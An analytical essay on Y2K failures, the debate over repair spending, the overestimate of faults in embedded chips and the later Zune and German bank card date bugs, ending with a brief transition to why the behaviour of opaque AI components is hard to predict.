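Setting a clock back was not always possible or safe. In the PLC case in The CFO, the terminal and software used to program the controller were themselves non-compliant, so engineers might not have been able to change its clock. A clock with a deliberately wrong date can also conflict with other computers. Thomas writes that on the morning of 1 January 2000, equipment that reported runway visibility at British airfields compared its date with the master computer's, found a significant difference and shut down.

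## What happened after 1 January 2000, and what repair explains

The runway equipment was one of hundreds of systems that failed in the first weeks of 2000. Two long lists describe these failures. One, the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000), relies mostly on national Y2K coordinators. The other, in the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, draws on public and private sources, including news services. The committee warned that it could not verify each incident or be sure that a date fault had caused it.

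### Which layer failed

Apart from hospital equipment, the Center's list describes about 40 failures of ordinary software, about ten of supervisory systems and about eight of embedded devices. Some entries are too vague to classify, and others are debatable because, for example, a ticket machine may contain an ordinary PC. The Center heard mainly from governments, and most of the failures were in government services, so offices are probably over-represented. The counts show where people noticed failures, but they aren't failure rates.

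The software failures were mostly in systems that constantly calculate with dates, such as payrolls, customs records and court files. American contractors for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, according to GAO. Most came from doctors and hospitals that had not upgraded their systems. Thomas mentions a New York video shop that billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years.

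The following table gives some of the better-described failures in the other two layers.

| Layer | What failed | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded device | All 18 breath-testing instruments of the Hong Kong police | No test results until repair, within 10 days | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| Embedded device | Older cash registers in Greece | Showed the year 1900 | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
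| Embedded device | 800 slot machines in Delaware | Shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900 | Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem |
| Supervisory system | Controls for lifts and air conditioning in a Kazakh government building | Worked normally once staff reset the date to 1999 | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| Supervisory system | Temperature monitoring at a Venezuelan aluminium plant | Staff ran the plant manually | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
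| Supervisory system | Wind-shear alerts at eight American sites | Out of action for about two hours | GAO |

The breath testers and slot machines had functional failures, but most of the listed devices only showed a wrong date. Kyte had offered to eat any fax machine that failed at midnight. A few fax machines in the Philippines displayed the wrong date but otherwise worked, so they would not have counted. The Senate committee listed fax and telex failures in government offices in Botswana, which might have counted.

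The supervisory failures were potentially more serious. Wind shear is a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. GAO noted that losing the alerts could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. In the Kazakh building, the fault was in the system that controlled the lifts, which fits the earlier finding that lifts themselves were not at risk.

The Venezuelan case shows how easily people could mistake a fault in one layer of a system for a fault in another. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000) summarises the coordinators' call of 4 January. By then 142 countries had reported, and the coordinators heard of only two outages, one of them a failed "temperature gauge" in Venezuela. In February the Center described it as a monitoring system, custom-built for the plant by an outside firm, that had room for only two digits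 of the year, although "temperature gauge" sounds like an embedded device.

The energy-management system in a federal building in Chicago switched to the date 4 January 1980. Neumann gave this date as the fallback for old PCs, so the system probably ran on one.

Some failures came from the repairs themselves. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended as Y2K fixes disrupted the utility bills of 20,000 customers. A ground station fault left the US Defense Department unable to process data from one of its satellite intelligence systems. Thomas attributes the failure to a mistaken Y2K fix and says the complete loss of processing lasted two and a half hours. GAO reports that the station returned to full operation on 3 January.

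### The fifteen reactor shutdowns

The most alarming item on Thomas's list of failures is "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. His source was a page on a news site, which has since removed it.

Nuclear regulators reported nothing of the kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a statement on 1 January, *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000), covering all 103 operating plants. In another release, the NRC mentioned three plants that had shut down in the previous 36 hours but did not believe date faults were responsible. At one of them, Limerick in Pennsylvania, the main transformer had failed.

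Seven American reactors had date faults, according to EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000). Computers that tracked the weather failed briefly at four of them. The others had trouble with a clock for data displays, a record of people entering and leaving radiation-controlled areas, and a display of monthly trends. None of the faults affected how the plants ran, and staff cleared most of them by restarting the computer.

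The figure of 15 probably began as a count of such faults. Modern Power Systems reports that the European Atomic Forum, an industry body, counted 16 computer problems at nuclear plants worldwide: seven in the United States, five in Japan, two in Spain and two in Britain. The American, Japanese and Spanish cases add up to 14. One more from Ukraine would make 15, in exactly the four countries that Thomas names. The origin of the figure is an inference from this match.

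The two Spanish cases show how secondhand reports can exaggerate a small fault. The Center described a calculation fault at the Garoña plant, which staff fixed immediately, and a problem with access to restricted areas at Zorita, which took two hours to fix. It called both "non-critical". Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete*, an article about a preliminary version of the Center's list, places both cases at the critical end of the range and attributes them to reactor control systems.

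The Senate committee listed a failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that cut power generation by 45%, but did not say whether this meant the plant's output or the country's. The loss remains unconfirmed. *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), a statement from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reports that every country with nuclear plants had confirmed by mid-morning on 1 January that the rollover had caused no incident with implications for safety. This does not exclude a shutdown, because a reactor can shut down safely. But *Year 2000 rolls smoothly by Soviet-designed reactors*, from INSP, an American programme that worked with these plants, includes Ukraine among the countries where the rollover went well.

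Perhaps the most worrying nuclear fault was in Japan. Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* (2000) describes a failure at Fukushima Number 2 in the system that shows operators the position of the control rods, which regulate the reaction. The operators used another computer to check the rods. The display failed at 8.58 a.m., two minutes before midnight in Greenwich, so the system may have kept Greenwich time on a clock that ran slightly fast.

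### Failures that nobody reported

Official counts depended heavily on how governments collected them. The Center praised both Sweden and Japan for thorough reporting, yet Sweden, with about 9 million people, had found 87 problems by the middle of January, while Japan, with about 127 million, had a list that reached only 47. At Sweden's rate per head, Japan would have had more than 1,200. That difference is surely too large to come from the computers alone, so the two governments must have counted different things.

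The Japanese total also grew over time. The Japan Times' *No major Y2K errors reported at companies* (2000) puts the government's count at 25 on the evening of 4 January. The Senate committee later listed 50 problems at Japanese electronics firms alone, more than the Center's total for the whole country.

Britain was one of the 32 countries with no official incidents, but the Senate committee cited surveys in which about 5% of private British firms had computer failures. It also listed malfunctions in the finance, personnel or production systems of more than 15% of small businesses in France. The committee did not explain how the surveys defined a failure. If the surveys are even roughly right, thousands of failures never appeared on an official list.

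The lists also contain some false positives. The Senate committee included an emergency telephone system in Minneapolis that had trouble on 30 January because of an upgrade, and a half-hour power cut in Nevada with no stated link to dates. The Center listed water bills in Harare that were late partly because the clerks had not learned to use a new billing system.

Under-reporting therefore makes the number of minor failures almost impossible to estimate. It matters less for the prediction of mass failure, because a government can't conceal a long power cut or a closed airport from the people it affects. Failures between these extremes could still have gone unreported. For example, a private factory could have stopped for several hours on New Year's Day without anyone outside the company needing to know why.

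### Countries that spent little

The quiet rollover soon led people to ask whether governments and companies had spent too much. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center set out the argument of critics it did not name. They argued that countries had spent very different amounts but the consequences seemed much the same everywhere, so those that spent most could have spent less. A stronger version of the argument is that the danger must have been small from the start, because countries that did little to prevent it came to little harm.

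The Center replied that the real differences in spending were smaller than they looked. It published a "Y2K Spending Index" for 50 countries, which ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The index is meant to adjust for the number of automated systems in a country. Nobody had counted these, so the Center used telephone lines instead, as it explained in an appendix that Thomas quotes:

index = Y2K spending in 1999 ÷ number of telephone lines

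For the United States, $34 billion divided by 172 million lines gives about $198. The Center gives $195, presumably from unrounded figures. Italy's index was $97 and Venezuela's was $38.

Dividing by the number of telephone lines removes the effect of a country's size and some of the effect of its wealth. It does not adjust for wages, although a Bulgarian programmer cost much less than a Swedish one. It also gives a farmhouse's line the same weight as a refinery's.

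The index also leaves out spending before 1999. The Senate committee reported that International Data Corporation, the research firm that supplied the spending figures, put total American spending at $134 billion, or $779 per line, which is four times the index figure. The index would include almost all the spending of a country that started in 1999. The spending gap between early and late starters was therefore probably wider than the index suggests, which supports the critics' case.

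Even so, one reason a country could spend little and still avoid trouble is that it had less to repair. In his interview with the Office of International Information Programs, Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used manual or analog controls, which foreign forecasters had not known. The Senate committee admitted that little was known about how far other countries had automated their infrastructure. This explanation fits poor countries better than Italy, an industrial country that spent half as much per line as the United States. But a comparison with Italy could show at most that half the American effort was enough, not what would have happened with no effort.

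Late starters could also complete the job for less in total. The cost of repairing business software fell from $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies, because programmers developed tools that automated much of the work. This drop can't explain much of the gap in the index, which covers only 1999, when rich countries had the same tools.

Late starters could also use early starters' test results, which showed, as the Center wrote, that serious risks "were confined to a small number of situations". Early starters had paid for those tests, so their spending protected other countries as well as their own. A late starter's good result therefore does not show that the early spending was wasted.

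A third reply is that many owners set their clocks back. The Senate committee wrote that most repairs outside the United States were of this kind and would eventually need permanent replacements. This explains the good results, but it also supports part of the critics' case, because a machine that works with the wrong year did not need an expensive repair. Office software is different, because a payroll or a bank ledger needs the right date.

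Finally, many organisations put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation. At the Ekibastuz power station in Kazakhstan, the owners could not afford to replace computers they knew were non-compliant, so from 1 January staff had to run the station by hand, with 250 devices to control at every power unit. The Center acknowledged that this caused difficulties, but it listed no loss of power. The case gives some support to both sides, because the unrepaired supervisory computers were a real problem but people could manage without them.

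The comparison between countries also depends on the claim that outcomes were similar, which nobody could measure properly. Sweden topped the spending index and reported more failures than Japan, so anyone who took the official counts literally would conclude that repair made things worse. The comparison is good evidence that no country suffered a disaster, but it can't show how many smaller failures repair prevented.

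### Devices that nobody repaired

Whether repair prevented failures is easier to judge for embedded chips alone, because most of them were never repaired. Companies checked their control systems, but hardly anyone checked the washing machine at home or the thermostat in a small shop. If 2% of all chips had been about to stop their machines, people would have seen many of these unchecked devices stop.

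Suppose there were 100 million American homes with 20 chip-controlled devices each, or 2 billion devices. At a failure rate of 2%, 40 million would have stopped at the rollover. The chance that all 20 devices in a home kept working would have been 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one home in three would have had at least one failed device.

Small failure rates would have been harder to notice, because appliances break down anyway. If each device lasts ten years on average, about 550,000 of the 2 billion fail on an ordinary day.

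| Share of devices that fail at the rollover | Failures among 2 billion devices | Compared with an ordinary day's breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 million | 73 times as many |
| 0.1% | 2 million | Nearly 4 times as many |
| 0.001% | 20,000 | About 4% as many |

A failure rate of 2% would have been impossible to miss, but failures at a rate of 0.001% would have gone unnoticed among ordinary breakdowns. The lack of reports therefore rules out the higher forecasts for chips in general, but it does not confirm the Senate committee's revised rate or any other specific low figure.

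This inference rests on missing reports, which are weak evidence if nobody was in a position to make them. But small businesses did report other failures. The Senate committee listed a trucking firm in Portland that lost access to its accounts because it had not installed an upgrade, and South Korean video shops whose computers could not accept dates in 2000. These firms had not repaired their software and presumably had not repaired their thermostats and telephones either, but the lists contain very few failures of such devices. Part of the difference may be that shopkeepers replace a broken thermostat without reporting it.

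A more important limit on the inference is that household devices seldom used the year. A washing machine that counts minutes would survive the rollover however carelessly it was programmed. The result is therefore weak evidence about industrial equipment that keeps a calendar. If one household device in 20 kept a full date and 2% of those failed, the overall failure rate would be only 0.1%, and people might have noticed the 2 million failures mainly because they affected the same few products. The lists do include some consumer products that handled dates, such as Japanese mobile phones that deleted messages or did not display the date.

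Repair can't explain why so few household devices failed. Nor can it explain Kraft's low count of faulty controllers, because Kraft found all three by testing before the rollover. Repair explains much more about equipment that depended on dates, such as Visa's card terminals, which would have kept rejecting valid cards if banks had not corrected them.

### Whether the work was justified

The people who had led or overseen the work agreed that it was necessary. Less than a day after the rollover, UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported that officials were being asked whether the danger had been overblown. Koskinen answered that without repair, systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned". In his later interview, he said that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January if everyone had stopped repair work two years earlier.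 Most of his examples were financial systems and payrolls. He expected that telecommunications and some power systems would have declined over time.

The Senate committee also considered the spending justified, but for a slightly different reason. It argued that the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made the risk of doing nothing too great. That judgement could be right even if the danger later proved smaller, because it depends on what people knew when they had to decide. GAO was more cautious, and wrote that critical services "could have been disrupted" if any part of government or industry had neglected the problem.

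Thomas, who sold Y2K services and later audited the programme of Britain's air traffic controllers, called the outcome a near miss. He accepted that suppliers, consultants and headline writers had exaggerated the threat somewhat, but he thought it completely wrong to conclude that people should ignore expert warnings. He said so little failed partly because of the repairs and partly because systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared.

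All of these witnesses had reasons to think well of the work. Koskinen said he knew of no bank, power company or telephone company that felt it had wasted its money, but a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars is not an impartial judge. He also pointed out that no manager could have excused a major failure by citing the money saved. This explains why managers spent freely, but it does not show that the spending was necessary.

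Deciding whether to inspect does not require an accurate failure rate. Suppose that inspecting a plant costs $100,000 and a stoppage would cost $20 million. Inspection is worth the money if it lowers the chance of a stoppage by more than 0.5 percentage points (100,000 ÷ 20 million). A manager who thinks it will lower the chance by 20 points and another who thinks it will lower it by 2 points should both inspect. The inspections could therefore have been worthwhile even though the forecast that 2 to 5% of chips had the date problem was wrong, so their value can't be used to defend that forecast.

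Koskinen defended the repair programme, but said that most of the world's 30 to 50 billion embedded chips "turned out not to be date sensitive" and that the chance of a chip stopping an operation was relatively minor. He also thought the worry about chips had been useful. Until then, people had looked only at their financial systems, and the search for faulty chips led them to the control systems, where he thought the real risk lay.

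## Why the hidden layer was overestimated

When John Koskinen took charge of the US government's Y2K work, he called embedded chips "the growth industry of the problem". He told the Office of International Information Programs that he had met chip makers, equipment makers, power companies and telephone companies, and that none of them knew how big the problem was. People may have overestimated the danger from chips because they could not see inside them, but forecasters got other parts of Y2K wrong too, so we first need to check whether they did worst on the chips.

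### Did the chips draw the worst forecasts?

For computer systems in general, early forecasts of repair costs were sometimes too low. Koskinen said the federal government started with a Y2K budget of under $3 billion and ended up spending $8.5 billion. Part of the increase came from agencies taking the chance to replace old systems, in perhaps 20 to 25% of cases, rather than from underestimated repairs.

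Early forecasts put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Koskinen thought the true total was about $200 billion. He took an estimate of $100 billion for the United States and guessed that this was close to half. AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust*, by a consultant who had worked on Y2K, mentions reports of up to $500 billion, which would make the forecasts about right.

The largest recorded error was in the forecasts of lawsuits. According to AgileConnection, legal groups predicted claims of up to $1 trillion, but the damages paid probably did not exceed $1 million, a figure AgileConnection takes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

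| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with a date fault | 2–5% (House committee) | 0.4% of Kraft's controllers | 5.5 to 14 times too high |
| US federal spending | Under $3 billion | $8.5 billion | Nearly 3 times too low, or more |
| Worldwide spending | $300–600 billion | About $200 billion (Koskinen) | 1.5 to 3 times too high |
| Damages from lawsuits | Up to $1 trillion | About $1 million at most | A million times too high |

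These errors can't be ranked because they measure different things: a share of chips, a repair bill and a court award. The size of the error in the first row also depends on which outcome figure is used. The older forecast of 2 to 3% was 2,000 to 3,000 times the Senate committee's poorly documented figure of 0.001%. The trillion dollars was an upper limit, and there were few lawsuits because few systems failed.

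Most forecasts for other countries had no numbers. In a 1999 panel in Machine Design, Ed Stengel expected most other countries to have much larger problems than the United States, while Joel Orr expected smaller ones because they had fewer computers. Orr was closer, but without numbers nobody can calculate how far off Stengel was.

Stengel also quoted Gartner's estimates of the chance of a critical failure at large companies, ranging from 15% in banking to 66% in farming and food processing. The surveys after the rollover found computer failures at about 5% of private British firms and malfunctions at more than 15% of small French businesses. Gartner's estimates may therefore have been several times too high, but they covered software as well as chips, and the surveys covered different firms after years of repairs.

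There is one direct comparison between layers. Dataquest reported that the threat from embedded systems was "at least four times larger" than the threat from mainframe applications, the programs on large office computers. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center's list of failures has about 40 in ordinary software and 18 in supervisory systems and embedded devices together. Dataquest did not define "threat", and the Center heard mostly about government offices. However, owners had put more work into repairing their software, which should have reduced the number of software failures.

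Repair also makes the chip forecast look worse than the software forecasts. Owners repaired most of the important business software, so nobody found out how much of it would have failed, but the chip forecast could be fairly tested against the unrepaired chips in homes and small shops. Some software forecasts may have been just as exaggerated, but nobody could show it. The evidence supports the claim that people overestimated the share of chips that would fail and were wrong to think the chips more dangerous than the software, but not the broader claim about the "largest" overestimates.

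### Borrowed rates and loose definitions

Forecasters may have taken a fault rate from equipment already suspected of faults and applied it to every chip in the world. If so, the published rates should be about right for devices that use dates and much too high for the rest, such as door chimes. Kraft's results are consistent with this. The fault rate among its controllers with a date function was within the House committee's range, but the rate among all its controllers was only a tenth as high.

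Some later figures seem to repeat the same mistake. The health-care magazine RT's *Preparing for the Millennium* said many leading authorities agreed that there were more than 70 billion embedded systems, of which 7 to 8% might fail. That would mean at least 4.9 billion failures. Kyte had also given a figure of 7%, but for temporary anomalies in microprocessors mounted with a clock. RT may have found its number elsewhere. The New York Review of Books was more careful, reporting that 1 to 2% of 50 billion chips had calendar functions that "may produce errors" and that owners had largely tested and repaired the most vital systems.

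Some of the counts fail a simple check. NCPA, an American think tank, wrote that a single power company could have "billions" of embedded chips and that the industry had about 3,200 companies. With one billion chips each, those companies would have had 3.2 trillion, about 45 times RT's figure for the whole world.

People also treated non-compliance as failure. This would produce forecasts that match the number of date faults but greatly exceed the number of stopped machines, which is what happened in electric power. Since the utilities had already picked out the critical components, a borrowed rate can't explain why the supply was uninterrupted despite NERC's non-compliance rate of nearly 3%. Kraft, by contrast, counted date faults of every kind, so a loose definition of failure can't explain its low overall rate.

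McCormick's aviation example shows how easily a reader could confuse the two. He asked readers to imagine an aircraft losing its engines and navigation at 35,000 feet, then wrote that the airline KLM had found over 120 non-compliant chips on board. He did not say how many chips KLM had tested, or whether any of the non-compliant ones affected the engines. An official category could also mislead readers, because a fault can have implications for safety without preventing a safe shutdown. Science News (1999) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had described 12 problems, including one in a coolant-level indicator, as having "safety implications". By September the Commission had found no problem in the systems needed to shut a plant down safely.

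The two mistakes multiply. If one chip in ten uses a date, and one date fault in ten stops a machine, a forecaster who ignores both facts will overestimate the number of failures by a factor of 100. No other explanation accounts for so large an error while assuming so little bad faith. The others mostly help explain why nobody corrected it.

### Who judged the equipment

Kyte wanted engineers in charge instead of the IT department because, he said, according to Tech Monitor, the most common reason embedded-systems projects had failed so far was that companies had given the job to the wrong people. If he was right, computer people should have given higher estimates than the engineers who ran the machines.

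A person's profession was a poor guide to his estimate of the problem, as *Machine Design*'s panel shows on a small scale. Raymond Neff said that almost all microprocessor chips process dates with two-digit years "encoded in their hardware". He was wrong, because most chips have no date at all. Jon Arnold, who had worked on Y2K for electric utilities since 1994, said that critical systems had few problems. But Orr, also on the panel, had worked with computers at a technical level all his career, and he said that most of his colleagues found it hard to believe the problem was very great. Engineers such as Henderson had also given some of the most serious warnings about backups.

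Computer people may have had more trouble with how to inspect the chips. IndustryWeek wrote that there was "almost no way to test embedded systems". The analyst Rich Bergeon told the magazine that programmers could study the code inside a processor if the company had it, but that companies rarely did. People used to office software inspect a program by reading its code, so a chip without available code looks impossible to check. An engineer could check a good deal without the code by finding out how the machine used dates and setting its clock forward.

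Hospitals did not always have an engineer to ask. Relias Media's *Software vs. embedded systems* advised emergency department managers to get help from their information systems department or from vendors. This was sensible advice for managers who could not recognise an embedded chip, but it gave the job to the kind of staff Kyte wanted to exclude.

### What a supplier's silence meant

Many vendors refused to give hospitals a letter guaranteeing their equipment, or filled the letter with legal qualifications. In Control Design, Dan Miklovic of Gartner described companies that published compliance information on the Web, then switched to more cautious statements once lawyers became involved. One large service firm stopped taking new plant-floor work because it had reached its lawyers' limit on legal exposure.

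Some suppliers did not know whether their chips were compliant. McCormick reported that the chip maker Lucent could not judge more than half of its chips, because they ran programs that its customers had supplied. The figure does not show how many of those chips were faulty.

A buyer could easily have taken silence for an admission. Suppose that 1% of products have a fault, and that suppliers of faulty products stay silent 90% of the time. If suppliers of sound products stay silent only 10% of the time, the chance that a silent supplier's product is faulty is:

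0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%

But if lawyers persuade 80% of the suppliers of sound products to say nothing, the chance that a silent supplier's product is faulty falls to 1.1%, barely above the starting rate. These percentages are invented, but a supplier's silence did reveal less about its products as more suppliers stayed silent on legal advice.

Some suppliers had commercial reasons as well. Thomas writes that many saw Y2K as a business opportunity and forced customers to upgrade unnecessarily. Some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so the customer would have had to count a harmless machine as suspect.

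### Sellers and stories

Consultants also gained from high estimates. In the AgileConnection article, the writer admits that he profited from the scare, and that "smart testers" attached everything on their wish lists to Y2K once managers were frightened enough to pay. McCormick, who advised readers to treat every component as guilty until proven innocent, was a vice president of a consulting company.

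Koskinen thought sellers' interests were a very minor part of the story. He said that many large organisations did the work with their own staff, that suppliers often gave repairs away, and that salesmen could not easily fool the people who ran big companies. He was defending a programme he had led, but two better reasons support his view. Consultants could also make money by frightening customers about payroll software, so their interests don't explain the error about chips in particular. Kyte, who worked for Gartner, a seller of Y2K advice, published one of the lowest rates for microcontrollers.

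Newspapers wanted alarming examples, and a few stories appeared repeatedly. Thomas's lecture and Redmond Channel Partner both mention the Chrysler plant whose doors would not open. Redmond Channel Partner also describes a lift stopping because of a missed service as something likely to happen, and FindLaw's *Embedded System*, an article of legal and business advice, includes the same failure in an imaginary Monday morning. AgileConnection reports it as an actual event, in which lifts in New York "froze" during a test because their software registered 99 years without maintenance. It cites "various news reports" without naming any. Some lift may have stopped, but by Koskinen's account testing had cleared lifts in general.

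The same AgileConnection list includes a story about firefighters using axes to free people from a Californian office building during a Y2K test, which the author concedes "may be an urban legend". It also includes a report that Boeing found Y2K problems in 750 aircraft, more than 50 of which would have been unable to fly. If true, this was a serious find, but like the KLM figure it has no total, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

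Repeated stories can make a rare event seem common, especially when readers have no count of how often it happens. A programmer who doubted a story about business software could look at the code, but the owner of a sealed device had to pay for a test or ask the supplier, who might not answer. The hidden layer probably mattered mainly because it let the original mistakes last longer, although it did not cause them.

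### The clock that no test could reach

In 1999 a more extreme claim circulated that many chips contained an undocumented clock, separate from the one users could see and set. An engineer who moved the visible clock forward would leave the hidden one unchanged, so the device could pass its roll-forward test and still fail at the rollover. It is not clear who first made this claim or on what evidence.

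The claim was persuasive because milder versions of it were true. As Berger had pointed out, a custom-made chip could contain a clock that no catalogue listed. *Year 2000* explained that nobody could fully test a power station by advancing one central clock, because many controllers kept their own time. Desktop computers had a documented version of the same problem. Most programs got the date from the BIOS, the PC's built-in start-up software, which could correct a century that the clock chip got wrong. But GCN's *PC managers seek the real deal on real-time clocks* (1998) reported that some operating systems, including Windows NT, read the clock chip directly. A PC could therefore pass a test through the BIOS and still give some software the wrong year. Intel and Microsoft gave government managers conflicting advice.

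*Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, a column in Communications of the ACM, makes a careful case for distrusting clean tests. The columnist quoted the software engineer Harlan Mills: "Planned testing is a source of anecdotes, not data." He argued that a device with no clock can still have a date problem if it receives dates from another system or if someone loaded them with the program, though he did not claim that chips had secret clocks. A program that has no need for dates may also process them because its programmers reused code from elsewhere. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, also warned that systems without a clock could pass dates on.

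Engineers and analysts generally answered such worries by looking for a way the date could reach the program. The NZ Herald wrote that embedded systems could not pose a risk without access to date information. Miklovic had advised in 1998 that if a device has no clock function and no way to enter a date, even in maintenance mode, or to display one, the owner should ask the vendor to confirm that it doesn't use dates, and need not do much more.

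Miklovic's question about where someone enters the date shows the weakness in the hidden-clock claim. A clock has the correct date only after somebody or something sets it. If the device has a way to set the hidden clock, an engineer can use it to test the clock. Otherwise, the clock has been counting from an arbitrary date and will probably not reach 2000 at the real midnight. A chip maker could avoid this by setting the clock at the factory and sealing in a battery, but the battery would have to last for years, and an inspector who opened the device would have a fair chance of noticing it. The wrong date would also have no effect unless a program read the clock and acted on the year.

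Clean roll-forward tests could not refute the claim that some devices had dangerous hidden clocks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a device has one. The test can't reach such a clock, so a device that is otherwise sound will pass whether or not it has one. Because a pass is equally likely in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10%, even after a thousand tests. An engineer could change it only with a method that could detect the clock, such as an emulator that records what the processor reads.

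The rollover was also a test, but only of clocks that showed the right date. Hidden clocks that had started from arbitrary dates might not have reached 2000 yet, but their failures would be spread out over time. If a million faulty clocks reached 2000 at random times over 20 years, about 137 devices would fail each day worldwide, and nobody would notice them among ordinary breakdowns. The claim predicted mass failure only if the clocks agreed on the date, and the quiet rollover is good evidence against that version of the claim.

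### A wrong estimate and a right decision

Orr told *Machine Design* that he expected Y2K itself to do very little harm, but his family was storing two weeks' worth of water, food and medical supplies. This was consistent with his forecast, since the supplies were cheap and would have been very useful if he was wrong. He was also worried about what other people might do "just in case".

Legal and business advice also treated unknown devices as faulty. In October 1999, FindLaw told owners that if they could not find out whether a device made after 1965 would fail, they should assume that it would and plan to work without it. This is a reasonable rule for a factory with nine weeks left, but using it to count faults is a mistake. If 4 of 1,000 devices are known to be faulty and the owner can't judge 500 others, the rule would count 504 failures, or about 50%, even though the true rate might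 be below 1%.

A worked example shows how wrong an estimate can be before it changes the decision. Suppose a factory has 50 controllers, and each one that fails at the rollover costs $400,000 in lost production. Testing all of them at $500 each costs $25,000. The factory could instead spend $50 per controller to find out which ones use dates, and test only those. If a tenth do, as at Kraft, this costs $2,500 for the sorting and $2,500 for five tests, or $5,000 in total. Assume both methods find every fault and each failure causes a separate loss.

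| Share of controllers that would stop production | Expected loss without testing | Worth $25,000 to test all? | Worth $5,000 to sort first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4% | $80,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | No | Yes |
| 0.001% | $200 | No | No |

A manager who took the House committee's lowest figure as a failure rate would have sorted and tested his controllers. So would one who knew Kraft's rate and feared that every date fault would stop production. Even if only a quarter of the faults would stop production, which lowers the rate to the 0.1% row, the cheaper method is still worthwhile. The first manager's estimate would then be 20 times too high, but he would still be right to check everything except very simple devices such as those in the last row.

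The exact estimate matters more when the remedy is expensive. If replacing a controller costs $4,000, replacing all 50 costs $200,000, which looks worthwhile against an expected loss of $400,000 but wasteful against one of $80,000. Testing the controllers costs much less than replacing them, whichever estimate is right.

Unnecessary repairs can also do harm. AgileConnection cites an estimate by Capers Jones that every 100 Y2K fixes left seven new defects that testing had not found. If Kraft had rewritten the programs in all 832 controllers to remove three faults, it would have introduced about 58 new ones at that rate. Jones's figure came from audits of Y2K projects in general, so it may not apply to small controller programs, and many of the new defects might have been trivial. But a forecaster who exaggerated the fault rate to prompt action could have persuaded people to change equipment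 that was better left alone.

A high figure can also be an honest average of very different possibilities. An expert in 1997 might have thought there was a 90% chance that 0.01% of chips were faulty and a 10% chance that 20% were. His average would be about 2%. If the true rate turned out to be 0.01%, his figure would look 200 times too high, although he had considered that rate by far the most likely. The House committee, however, presented its 2 to 5% as the share of chips that had the problem rather than as an average of this kind, and that share was wrong for chips as a whole.

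### Two faults that nobody was looking for

People made the opposite error with embedded date faults once the scare was over. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze as they started up. The cause was a few lines of code in the driver for the clock, which came from the chip's supplier, Freescale. The clock counted days from the start of 1980, and the driver turned the count into a year by subtracting one year's days at a time:

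1. If more than 365 days remain, continue. Otherwise stop.
2. In an ordinary year, subtract 365 and go on to the next year.
3. In a leap year, subtract 366 and go on to the next year, but only if more than 366 days remain.
4. Return to step 1.

On 31 December 2008, exactly 366 days remained. Because this was more than 365 but not more than 366, the program subtracted nothing, returned to step 1 and looped forever. The next day 367 days remained, so the subtraction worked and the player could start again. Microsoft told owners to let the battery run down and restart the player on 1 January. The first Zunes had gone on sale in late 2006, so this was their first 31 December in a leap year. The aluminium smelters had also stopped on 31 December of a leap year, 1996.

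In January 2009, just after the Zunes recovered, German banks were issuing cards with chips that could not handle the year 2010. From 1 January 2010, cash machines and shop terminals rejected many of these cards. German banking associations estimated that about 30 million cards were affected, most of them debit cards from the savings banks. The maker, the French company Gemalto, accepted that its chips were at fault. Banks got most of the cards working by changing the software in their machines to bypass the faulty part of the chip.

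The most likely cause is confusion between two ways of storing numbers. In the decimal format common in clock chips, the year 10 is stored in a byte as the digits 1 and 0. A program that reads that byte as an ordinary binary number gets 1 × 16 + 0 = 16. The two readings agree from 00 to 09, so the mistake has no visible effect until 2010. Some Australian payment terminals jumped to 2016 on the same day, as this confusion would make them do, but the explanation is still an inference for the German cards.

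These faults were no better hidden than those of 1999, and a roll-forward test to the right day would have exposed either of them. In 1999 everyone knew which midnight to test, but neither 31 December 2008 nor 1 January 2010 was known as a dangerous date. The error was that hardly anyone thought there was anything to estimate for either day, not that someone had published an estimate that was too low.

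The Zune also shows a limit to the reasoning that correctly cleared so many devices before 2000. A player doesn't need the year to play a song, although it may need the date for minor jobs like checking whether a rented song has expired. An inspector who asked only what the machine was for might have passed it, just as Turley passed the lift. The columnist's warning about reused code fits the Zune fault well, since the driver came from another company. The German cards were a more obvious risk, because payment cards must handle dates and Visa's terminals had failed over expiry years in the 1990s.

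Both faults were in mass-produced designs, so a low average failure rate would have given no useful warning. Thirty million cards are only 0.12% of the older estimate of 25 billion chips in use, and there were surely many more chips by 2010. A forecast that 0.1% of chips would fail that year would have sounded reassuring, but millions of Germans would still have had trouble paying. These two cases are known only because they went wrong in public. They show that serious embedded date faults still reached customers after 2000, but they don't show that people now underestimate such faults in general.

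## How a hidden fault in an AI component differs from a date fault

Anyone with the source code of the Zune's clock driver could find its fault by reading a few lines. A trained AI model's behaviour depends instead on a very large number of numerical parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the outputs are good enough. No single parameter corresponds to a rule like "subtract 366 in a leap year". An opaque AI component is a model of this kind inside a product or process. Its owner can have a complete copy of the parameters and still be unable to predict what the component will do.

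### Undisclosed models and unreadable models

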